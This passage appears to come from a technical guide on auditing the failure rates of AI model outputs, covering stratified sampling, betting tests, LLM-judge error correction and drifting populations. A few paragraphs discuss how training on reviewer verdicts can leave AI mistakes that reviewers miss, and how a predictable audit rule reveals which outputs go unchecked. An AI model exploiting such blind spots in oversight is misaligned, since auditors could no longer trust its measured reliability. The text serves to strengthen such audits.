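| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The combined method was usually the best of the three, but on a smaller set of digits with 80 labels, it reached 2.2 while importance sampling alone reached 3.4. Proportional allocation sets each stratum's share of the labels regardless of the scores, which hurts when the scores are good at telling strata apart. On MNIST, a method that updated its selection probabilities from early labels did better still, at 10.3 and 12.8.

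These results are encouraging for auditing when error rates are low, since a simple random sample of 500 from the company data would contain only about two errors. But the tests did not include language models, whose scores may be much less informative. The researchers also tried several ways of turning scores into selection probabilities, whereas an auditor has to choose one before seeing the labels.

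### Testing for groups that fail too often

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what an auditor can conclude if she chooses each case after seeing the previous results, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a minimum share of the population and has an accuracy below a threshold. The groups must be defined by the requests, not the verdicts, or the auditor could gather the failures into a group with zero accuracy.

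Zhou and colleagues test two hypotheses at once:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has failed the audit.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, by a chosen label number *m* at the latest, her strategy will have begun to pick only groups below the threshold. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

Both tests are anytime-valid and use the kind of betting described earlier for overall failure rates. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random item from it, and bets on the result.

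In the running example, suppose the rule is that no group with at least 2% of the outputs may fail more than 15% of the time. Both C and D break this rule. If the auditor suspects that D fails half the time, she can bet so that each failure multiplies her wealth by 0.50/0.15, or 3.33, and each pass by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. Her suspicion is correct, so she would need only about ten labels to reach 20 dollars and reject the hypothesis that D fails at most 15% of the time. C fails 20% of the time, which is much closer to the limit, so it would take about 330 labels even with the best bets.

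The auditor may waste some labels before finding a bad group, so Zhou and colleagues also test a version that divides the first dollar among many possible starting points. This keeps early losses from using up all her wealth. Another version adjusts the assumed failure rate as results arrive.

### What a passed audit means

A system cannot reliably pass the audit before label *m*. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until then, any valid test with a 5% error probability has at most a 5% chance of correctly rejecting the auditor's hypothesis, because a strategy that is about to find a failure mode can produce the same results as one that never will. From label *m* onwards, the auditor bets that the groups she picks meet the standard. With a limit of 15%, she needs 19 passes to reach 20 dollars, even if there are no failures.

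A pass shows only that her strategy did not settle on groups below the threshold. A pass certifies that the system has no failure modes if the strategy is consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups it picks eventually fall below the threshold and stay there. Strategies that keep exploring while they learn can meet this condition. With a consistent strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit, but an auditor with *m* = 40 cannot use this result to determine whether her strategy has learned enough.

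A certified system could still have the 200 grave failures. If they were all in one group of the minimum size, they would be 1% of its 20,000 outputs, far below the 15% limit.

### Experiments with the paired tests

Zhou and colleagues first used 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA dataset. They simulated the verdicts so that accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the worst version and 60–77% in the mildest, and at least 85% in the other subjects. The threshold was 85%, the minimum group size was 5%, and *m* was 40. They simulated 100 audits per setting, each with at most 250 labels. The adaptive auditor retrained small neural networks after every label to predict which questions the system would get wrong.

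The best adaptive test combined adjustable bets with many starting points. Strategies fixed in advance, such as sampling equally from every subject, detected the failure mode much less often and frequently passed systems that had one. An auditor who already knew where the failure mode was could detect it with 15 to 25 labels. No method reported a failure mode when there was none, but the adaptive auditor needed more labels than the fixed strategies to pass a system.

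The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The data contained 2,268 verdicts across 81 notes and 28 categories. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. In 40 repeated audits of up to 400 labels, the adaptive auditor sampled the less accurate categories much more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. The same combination of bets again did best among the adaptive tests. Because this system had failure modes, the experiment tested whether the audit detects them, but not whether a pass can be trusted.

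### Why these cases cannot estimate an average

An auditor who concentrates her sampling where she finds failures learns mostly about the groups she samples. Suppose she labels 40 outputs from D and 10 from A. About 20 of the 50 fail, or 40%, although the overall rate is 3.75%. Weighting by stratum does not correct this, because she has no labels from B or C. Two assistants could get identical results in her audit but have very different failure rates in those two groups.

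An auditor who follows hunches also cannot use the weighted scores that keep other adaptive estimates unbiased, because those scores require selection probabilities and she has none. The paired tests don't need these probabilities because they are used only to support the weaker claim that some group fails too often, and each bet is fair for the group she chose. If she also wants to estimate the overall failure rate, she can set aside some labels for a random sample. With 500 of her 1,000 labels under Neyman allocation, the standard error would be 0.58 points.

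Zhou and colleagues note that a group found using test cases the auditor writes herself may be smaller than the minimum size, because those cases may not resemble what users send.

### Failures that appear only on repetition

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. By the zero-failure bound, five clean answers rule out only failure probabilities above 45%. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing five attempts in a row and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150 attempts.

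Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied whether an auditor can predict which clean prompts will fail later. They ran two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. They collected five answers per prompt in one run and 150 per prompt in another, and used an automatic judge to label the answers.

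| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Failing answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failing answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failures in 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and most of Gemma's.

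To predict the hidden failures, the researchers trained a model on the results of the short run, using the prompts' embeddings and features of their wording. They split the data by intent, so the model never trained on prompts with the same intent as those it had to rank. Among the tenth of clean prompts ranked most likely to fail, 201 of 493 (40.8%) failed in the longer run for Qwen, 2.54 times the average rate for clean prompts. For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, 1.87 times the average.

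A simpler rule did almost as well. Ranking clean prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed gave 2.40 times the average for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. This supports searching near known failures, at least on this benchmark.

About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's still ranked outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater caution that a low score does not establish safety, and that failure rates among the selected prompts do not estimate the rate for the whole population. They also tried 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, but found too few hidden failures to conclude much. One setting had only two, one of which ranked in the top tenth.

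Errors by the judge may account for some of the hidden failures. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 at random, 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 answers. Gemma's 3.8% suggests that random false flags were rarer than one in 1,000 on its answers, but for Qwen the study cannot separate them from real failures.

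## Wrong labels, changing outputs and outputs that react to the audit

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate if the population is fixed before selection, the auditor knows the selection probabilities, and every label is correct. Each output then has one verdict that does not depend on the audit, and only the random selection determines which verdicts she sees.

Audits of language models can break all of these conditions. Reviewers make mistakes, assistants keep producing outputs, developers update the assistants, and outputs written after the audit's rules become known may depend on those rules.

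### Correcting for reviewer error

Suppose a reviewer detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of outputs she flags is

$$q=d\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

| Group | True failure rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| B | 4% | 5.5% | 35% |
| C | 20% | 19.6% | 8% |
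| D | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| All | 3.75% | 5.3% | 36% |

A appears to fail almost five times as often as it really does, because nearly all its outputs are sound and each sound output has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged. In D, missed failures outnumber false alarms, so the flagged share is lower than the true failure rate. A larger sample does not correct this bias. If the auditor labeled 100,000 randomly chosen outputs, the 95% interval would run from about 5.2% to 5.4% and exclude the true rate of 3.75%.

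If she knows both error rates, she can solve the equation for *p*:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

For the whole population, the corrected rate is (0.053 − 0.02)/0.88, or 3.75%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The model's detection rate was 87.1% and its false-alarm rate was 3.2%. The correction mattered most where the raw rate was only 5% to 8%. It changed raw rates of around 20% by less than one percentage point, because with these error rates misses and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of 20%. For the reviewer in the running example, they cancel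 out at about 17%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With a simple random sample of 1,000, the standard error rises from 0.60 to 0.80 percentage points. Under Neyman allocation it rises from 0.41 to 0.70, and A should now get 553 labels instead of 378 because false alarms make its labels more variable. The corrected rate for a single stratum can also be negative. With 378 labels in A, this happens about 30% of the time, when the reviewer flags fewer than 2% of them. The auditor should leave the negative value in the weighted sum, since replacing it with zero would make the overall estimate too high on average.

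Tests need the same adjustment. To show that fewer than 5% of outputs fail, the auditor has to show that the reviewer would flag fewer than 6.4%. With the best bets and a simple random sample, this takes about 2,800 labels instead of 1,670.

### Estimating the error rates

The auditor usually has to estimate *d* and *f* from a calibration set, a collection of outputs whose correct verdicts she has established by a more thorough check. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. If the set contains $m_s$ sound outputs and $m_f$ failing ones, it is approximately

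$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_s}+p^2\frac{d(1-d)}{m_f}\right].$$

With 1,000 labels and a calibration set of 100 sound and 100 failing outputs, the standard error is 1.73 points, more than twice what it would be if the error rates were known. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. An allocation rule from Lee and colleagues would use about eight sound outputs for each failing one, which would lower the standard error to 1.43 points.

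They simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracy rates, their corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel.

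### Error rates that differ between strata

The same reviewer may be more reliable in some strata than in others. People searching images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. Training does not remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports it among radiologists and airport screeners too.

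Reading text is a different task, but reviewers may have a similar problem. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that reviewers struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they review is fine. AI reviewers can also vary their effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more figures as that rate rose. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

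If the reviewer misses 40% of failures in A but the auditor corrects for a 10% miss rate, A's estimated failure rate is 0.33% instead of 0.5%. To reduce this problem, the auditor can shuffle outputs from all strata together and not tell the reviewer which stratum each one comes from. Under Neyman allocation, about 10% of the shuffled outputs fail, compared with 0.5% if the reviewer reads A separately.

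Differences in reviewer accuracy can also mislead the auditor about where to split. Suppose long and short answers in C both fail 20% of the time, but the reviewer detects 95% of failures in short answers and only 60% in long ones. With a 2% false-alarm rate, she flags 20.6% of the short answers and 13.6% of the long ones. The auditor might split C by length and conclude that short answers are worse. Reviewer accuracy can also hide a real difference. If short answers fail 15% of the time and long ones 25%, a reviewer with the same false-alarm rate who detects 95% of failures in short answers and 58% in long ones flags about 16% of each, so the auditor would see no reason to separate them.

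Merging strata is risky if the auditor also merges their calibration sets. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% in A and 5% in the other groups, with a detection rate of 90% everywhere. If she measures false alarms on equal numbers of sound outputs from each group, she gets an average of 4%. This is too high for the whole population, because most sound outputs are in A, and correcting with it gives a failure rate of 1.6% instead of 3.75%. Correcting each stratum separately gives the right answer.

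### A stratified correction

Separate corrections require a calibration set for every stratum, and small sets give poor estimates of the error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more from small sets by restricting the error rates to plausible ranges. In their method, an automatic judge labels a large number of outputs and people label a small sample of them. The stratified version works as follows:

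1. Divide the outputs into equal-sized strata according to the judge's confidence in its verdicts.
2. In each stratum, use the outputs with both kinds of label to calculate a range for the judge's detection rate and another for its false-alarm rate.
3. Find the failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that make all the observed labels most likely, keeping the two error rates within their ranges.
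4. Multiply each stratum's failure rate by its weight and add the results.

The ranges are 75% credible intervals, so each has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. For example, if the judge flags 18 of 20 known failures, the range for its detection rate is about 78% to 94%. More human labels narrow the ranges.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on a language model that sometimes gives unsafe answers. Compared with the best competing methods, the stratified version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% in the first test and by more than 30% in the second when human labels were scarce. Without strata, the reduction was at most about 9% in both tests.

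The method accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. In a simplified version with fixed error rates, Shen and colleagues prove that if those rates are wrong, the bias remains however many labels the auditor collects. They also show that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate matters far more than an equal error in the detection rate. The basic correction behaves the same way. If the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 2% when it is really 3%, her estimate for the whole population is 4.8%. If she assumes a detection rate of 90% when it is really 80%, her estimate is 3.3%, so an error ten times as large distorts the estimate less than half as much.

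The method also treats human labels as correct, so it cannot remove mistakes that the people and the judge both make.

### Systematic and shared errors

Suppose 5,000 of the 37,500 failures give advice that went out of date last year, and no reviewer knows it. Even if the reviewers make no other mistakes, their estimates will centre on 3.25%, and reading all one million outputs would give exactly that figure. A calibration set labelled by similar reviewers would not reveal the mistake either.

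Omissions are especially easy to miss. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in an AI-written legal document shows that an important case is missing, so a reviewer has to redo the research to find out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight automatic judge designs on clinical notes. The judges scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. For notes with a missing fact, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions or taking votes did not make the judges useful for finding omissions.

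A model became able to detect some omissions when it listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. One version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% at 6.2%. The correction formula requires the detection and false-alarm rates to differ, because when they are equal, its denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about the failure rate.

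In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect AI mistakes to become harder to detect. They discuss AI agents that do safety research, but part of their argument applies to any model trained on reviewers' verdicts. Such training discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues also expect AI systems to make some mistakes that people would not, which reviewers may not think to look for.

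In the running example, the reviewer detects 33,750 of the 37,500 failures and misses the other 3,750. If training removes 80% of the failures she detects and none of those she misses, 10,500 failures remain and her detection rate falls from 90% to 64%. An auditor who still assumes 90% would report a failure rate of 0.74% instead of 1.05%, which overstates the improvement.

A reviewer can also make the same error on many outputs. Suppose 40,000 sound outputs give a kind of advice on which the written rules are unclear. The estimate centres on 7.75% if a strict reviewer fails them all, and on 3.75% if a lenient one passes them all. The usual standard error does not include this difference, because all 1,000 labels come from one reviewer with one reading of the rules. Having several reviewers label the same outputs would expose the disagreement, unless they had all learned the same reading.

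Automatic judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The design-effect formula for sampling whole conversations makes these ten judges equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Three judges that were more accurate and came from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56, and all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, so no vote among them could have found the right answer on those items.

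Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in combining evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that a new AI system is safe, but if all ten depend on the same unproven assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results. Likewise, an auditor who runs ten audits with the same reviewer and rules reduces sampling error but does not test the reviewer or the rules.

To measure such errors, the auditor needs calibration outputs whose verdicts come from a different source, such as planted mistakes, later outcomes or experts who redo the work. Planted mistakes show only how well reviewers detect the kinds of mistakes she thought to plant.

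### When the population changes

*From Process to Evidence* contrasts reviewing a fixed set of legal documents with checking a newly generated document, and concludes that statistical methods do not apply to the second task. An auditor can still sample from a million finished outputs, because they form a fixed list. But she cannot use the failure rate she finds to determine whether any particular output is sound, and the rate does not cover outputs that the assistant has not yet produced.

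If outputs keep arriving, the auditor can treat each month's outputs as a separate population. She can sample without a complete list by selecting each output on arrival with probability 1/1,000, which gives her about 1,000 labels in a month with a million outputs. As with the weighted scores, she may change the probabilities as she learns, provided she sets each output's probability before it arrives.

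Strata help when only the mix of requests changes. Suppose D grows from 2% to 6% of the outputs and A shrinks from 70% to 66%. If the failure rates within the groups stay the same, the overall rate rises from 3.75% to 5.7%. The auditor can calculate the new rate from her old labels and the new weights. If she keeps the old weights, she will still report 3.75%.

An update to the model can change the failure rates. Suppose an update halves C's failure rate to 10% but raises A's from 0.5% to 2%. The overall rate rises from 3.75% to 4%. An auditor who has stopped sampling A and still uses her old estimate for it would report a fall to 2.95%. Pooling labels from before and after the update would give an estimate that describes neither version. Estimating each version separately is less precise. Even with the best allocation, if she had 500 labels for each version, the standard error of the difference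 between their overall rates would be nearly one percentage point, so she could not detect a change of 0.25 points.

Betting tests also have to restart after an update, because wealth won on the old version's outputs is not evidence about the new version. Restarting is legitimate when the new bets test a claim about a new population, but the error probability applies to each version separately. If ten successive versions all fail too often, ten independent tests, each with a 5% error probability, have up to a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one version.

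The reviewer's error rates may also change. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the detection and false-alarm rates do not. The share of flags that are correct is less stable, at 64% in the whole population but only 18% in A, so the auditor should not apply one population's figure to another.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that the judge's error rates depended on which model had written the answers. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. One judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 38 percentage points for Qwen's answers but by only 9 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but with one shared correction for both models, the estimate put it 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Separate corrections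 avoided this false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's error rates again after a model update, and may find that the judge is too weak for any correction to help.

### Predictable selection

Suppose an audit follows a published rule to stop sampling any stratum after 300 labels with no failures. The rule cannot change outputs written before the audit. But once the auditor clears a stratum, later outputs in it have no chance of being selected, and anyone who knows the rule can tell which outputs the auditor will not read.

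This can distort the results even if nobody intends to deceive. Developers who want to lower the measured failure rate will work on the failures that the audit reports. They have less reason to look for new failures in a cleared stratum, so if a change improves C but makes A worse, they see only the improvement. The clean labels from the earlier round remain valid for the outputs that existed then, but those outputs are not a random sample of what came later.

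The auditor can prevent this by setting a minimum random sampling rate for every stratum. She can publish the rate, provided nobody can predict which outputs she will draw. The rate must apply for as long as the audit continues, unlike a minimum quota for learning variances, which can end once she has learned them.

In the running example, the minimum requires no change if she already follows Neyman allocation, which gives A 378 labels, or about one for every 1,850 outputs, and samples the other groups at higher rates. The minimum constrains her when she believes that A never fails and wants to use its labels in other groups. The next table shows the effect of different minimum rates for a total of 1,000 labels. Labels beyond the minimum go to B, C and D in the best proportions.

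| Minimum rate | Labels in A | Standard error, A never fails | Standard error, A fails at 0.5% | Chance of finding a failure in A if 1% of it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.26 | Estimate biased | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 51% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 175 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 83% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 350 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 99.9% |

A minimum of 1 in 4,000 uses 17.5% of the budget on A but raises the standard error by only about 0.03 points if A is clean. A minimum of 1 in 1,000 uses the whole budget and amounts to proportional allocation, so the auditor can no longer adapt.

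With a low minimum sampling rate, a single failure can shift the overall estimate sharply, and the auditor may miss changes in small strata. At 1 in 10,000, each label in A represents 10,000 outputs, so one failure adds a percentage point to the estimated overall failure rate. If the auditor cleared a group the size of D, the same minimum would give her only two labels there, and she would need a higher rate or several rounds to notice a change.

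The chances in the last column assume correct labels. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the 350 labels at a minimum of 1 in 2,000 would include about seven flags even if A never failed. The auditor should therefore have someone recheck each flagged output before concluding that A has changed.

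## Tests on the outputs of language models

Researchers have tested parts of this design on real model outputs. They typically take outputs that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal only those that the design selects. They repeat the audit thousands of times to see how far its estimates fall from the true failure rate. Most of these sets of labelled outputs contain between 600 and 10,000 items, and their failure rates are usually higher than the 3.75% in the running example.

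### Strata from topics, confidence and scores

Topic is often the easiest feature to obtain for every output, but it may be unrelated to failure. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) estimated the accuracy of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and other subjects. When they grouped subjects that had similar kinds of facts, the groups made sense as topics but gave no information about accuracy. Some of their data contained errors that researchers had inserted at random, so grouping by topic could not have located them.

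One method for auditing knowledge graphs used language models to form the strata. Four models labeled each fact as correct or incorrect, and the method averaged the labels over all facts about the same subject. It then sorted the subjects into at most ten strata by this score. People checked randomly chosen facts from the strata until the 95% margin of error was at most five percentage points. On real-world graphs, this cost 11% to 54% less than sampling without strata or with strata based on the structure of the graph. However, the intervals are not anytime-valid, so 95% coverage is not guaranteed when the audit's own results determine when it stops.

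Counting the votes would have given a poor estimate of accuracy. On one graph, 85% of the facts were correct, but the model DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 52% of the correct facts and 18% of the false ones, which would put the accuracy at about 47%. Strata only need scores that separate more accurate groups from less accurate ones, because the accuracy of each group is estimated from human labels.

Running four large models on every fact in a graph of 20 million would be too expensive, so Marchesin and colleagues ran them on only 50,000. They then trained small models to predict the large models' votes and used the small models to score the remaining facts. An auditor with a million outputs could do the same.

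Strata can also be based on a model's stated confidence in its answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and give a probability that each answer was correct. On questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 percentage points. More confident answers were still more likely to be correct, so confidence was useful for forming strata.

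They then simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.54% of the questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly. They divided its answers into five bands of confidence, merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into a neighbour, and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical errors were:

| Allocation | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of labels per stratum | 4.56 |
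| Proportional | 2.46 |
| Neyman, with the true standard deviations | 2.41 |

A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation therefore lowered the variance by about a fifth, while equal allocation made the audit about as precise as a simple random sample of 75. Most answers fell into the high-confidence bands, so equal allocation used most of the labels on a small part of the population. Even allocating labels by the exact standard deviations was only slightly better than proportional allocation.

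Scores from a separate automatic judge can also define strata. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorts outputs by judge score and divides them into ten strata of equal size. One of its datasets, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer. The other three datasets record which of two responses people preferred. When 5% of the outputs were labelled, proportional allocation across the ten strata lowered the average squared error by 32% to 66% on the question-answering systems and by 6% to 36% on the preference data. Stratification no longer helped when the scores were shuffled among the outputs.

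Ten score bands can be too many when there are few labels. One preference dataset had four task groups, so dividing each into ten bands made 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of these strata got only two labels each. Five bands per group gave a slightly lower error with both judges tested.

### Correcting judge scores with human labels

Judge scores can also be part of the estimate itself. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the average judge score over all outputs. It then adds the average difference between human label and judge score in a labelled sample, which corrects for the judge's errors. In 2024, Adam Fisch and colleagues combined this method with strata. In the notation used here, the stratified version is

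$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\Big[\hat p_h+b_h\big(\bar s_h-\bar s_h^{\,\text{sample}}\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar s_h$ is the average judge score over the whole stratum and $\bar s_h^{\,\text{sample}}$ is the average over the labelled outputs. If the labelled outputs happen to look worse to the judge than the stratum as a whole, the correction lowers the estimated failure rate. The number $b_h$ sets the strength of the correction. A value of 0 gives the ordinary stratified estimate, and a value of 1 corrects for the full difference in scores.

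Suppose a judge flags 90% of the failures in the running example and 2% of the sound outputs, so it flags 5.3% of the million outputs. In a simple random sample, the human label minus the judge's flag averages −1.55 percentage points, and adding this to 5.3% gives an estimated failure rate of 3.75%. The next table compares ways of using the same judge with 1,000 human labels, assuming the auditor knows the best values for the correction and the allocation.

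| Use of the judge | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None, simple random sample | 0.60 |
| Full correction ($b=1$), no strata | 0.48 |
| Best correction ($b=0.63$), no strata | 0.40 |
| Flagged and unflagged strata, proportional allocation | 0.40 |
| The same strata, with correction | 0.40 |
| The same strata, Neyman allocation, no correction | 0.27 |

After the auditor stratifies by flag, correction adds nothing, because every output within a stratum has the same score. Changing the allocation still helps a great deal. It raises the number of labels among the flagged outputs from 53 to 300, because 64% of flagged outputs fail, compared with only 0.4% of the others.

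Detailed scores still vary within each stratum, but Liu and colleagues found that little of this variation was useful. With ten score strata and labels for a quarter of the outputs, the best possible linear correction, calculated using all the hidden labels, lowered the squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. When they estimated the correction from the sample, the effect ranged from a fall in squared error of about 3% to a rise of 1%. Riccardo Fogliato and co-authors had similarly reported in their 2024 framework for model evaluation that stratifying reduced the additional gain from correction in computer vision.

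An auditor who does use a correction should choose her strata differently. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) studies essays scored by a language model, some of which people re-score. It shows that the variance of the corrected estimate depends on the model's errors, not on the scores people give. Suppose people give English and Spanish essays the same average score, but the model scores English essays five points too high and Spanish ones five points too low. Separating the languages then improves the corrected estimate, although it would not improve an average of human scores alone. Strata where the model's errors vary more should also get more human scores.

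### How many labels a judge saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning the number of human labels. Let $n^*$ be the number that would give the desired precision without a judge, *N* the number of outputs the judge scores, and $R^2$ the share of the variance in human labels that the judge's scores explain. The required number of human labels *n* satisfies

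$$\frac1{n^*}=\frac1N+(1-R^2)\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right).$$

As *N* grows, *n* falls towards $n^*(1-R^2)$ but never below it. For example, if $n^*$ is 200 and $R^2$ is 0.7, an auditor with 2,000 judge scores needs 65 human labels, and would still need at least 60 no matter how many outputs the judge scored. The judge in the running example has an $R^2$ of 0.56, so 443 human labels would match a simple random sample of 1,000.

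The formula needs a value of $R^2$ from earlier data or a pilot. If the auditor assumed $R^2 = 0.8$ for this judge, she would plan for only 200 labels, and her standard error would be 0.89 points instead of 0.60.

Kim also considers two strata where the judge is more reliable in one than in the other. With 500 outputs in each and $R^2$ values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design that matches 200 ordinary labels uses 33 human labels in the first stratum and 61 in the second. Sampling both strata at the same rate would take about 101 labels instead of 94. Across the cases Kim examined, unequal sampling saved at most 12.9%. These calculations assume that human labels vary equally in both strata, so they leave out the main source of gain from Neyman allocation in the running example.

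An auditor can instead use all her human labels to measure the judge's error rates, and then apply the correction for judge error to its verdicts. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with labelling a simple random sample. Eight models each judged the MMLU-Pro answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs and over 413,000 verdicts. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for the same precision in only 6 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

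The comparison favored the judges. It allowed unlimited verdicts and left out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure the judges' error rates. Its baseline was also a simple random sample, which stratified sampling can improve on.

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct sampling. Most of GPT-5.5's answers are correct, so a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct sampling needed 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. The judge saved money there if a human label cost more than about 9 cents. In the least favourable of the six pairs, a label had to cost more than $21.55.

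How the auditor uses a judge can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In the running example, to match 1,000 simple random labels, she would need at least 763 labels if she used them to measure the judge's error rates, but only 443 if she used prediction-powered inference or stratified by the judge's flags. Random labels from the audited population give direct evidence about both the failure rate and the judge.

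### Allocating labels by judge confidence

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which can be roughly estimated from judge scores before any answers are labelled. The predicted variance is highest when the judge gives an answer a 50% chance of being acceptable, and almost zero when it gives a 99% chance. Liu and colleagues used these predictions to divide 250 labels among the ten strata of each question-answering system.

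Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, the five strata with the lowest scores contained no supported answers, so labels were more useful in the other strata. In the worst case, the judge scored the answers in its top stratum as almost certain to be supported, but people found only 77% of them supported. The rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, although the stratum was still a large source of error.

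Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests across all the datasets. Making them less extreme reduced the error in 20 of the 27, usually by moving the allocation closer to proportional. An auditor who allocates by judge confidence should therefore assume that the judge is overconfident.

### Why a pilot helps or fails

A pilot can reveal strata where the judge is confidently wrong, but it uses labels and gives noisy estimates. Liu and colleagues spent the first 50 of 250 labels on a proportional pilot, which gave five to each stratum. They divided the other 200 either by judge scores alone or by a rule learned from the pilot. The learned rule gave more labels to strata where the differences between human labels and judge scores varied more. It used the square root of the estimated standard deviation of these differences to limit the effect of chance.

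They also compared three ways of using the pilot labels in the final estimate:

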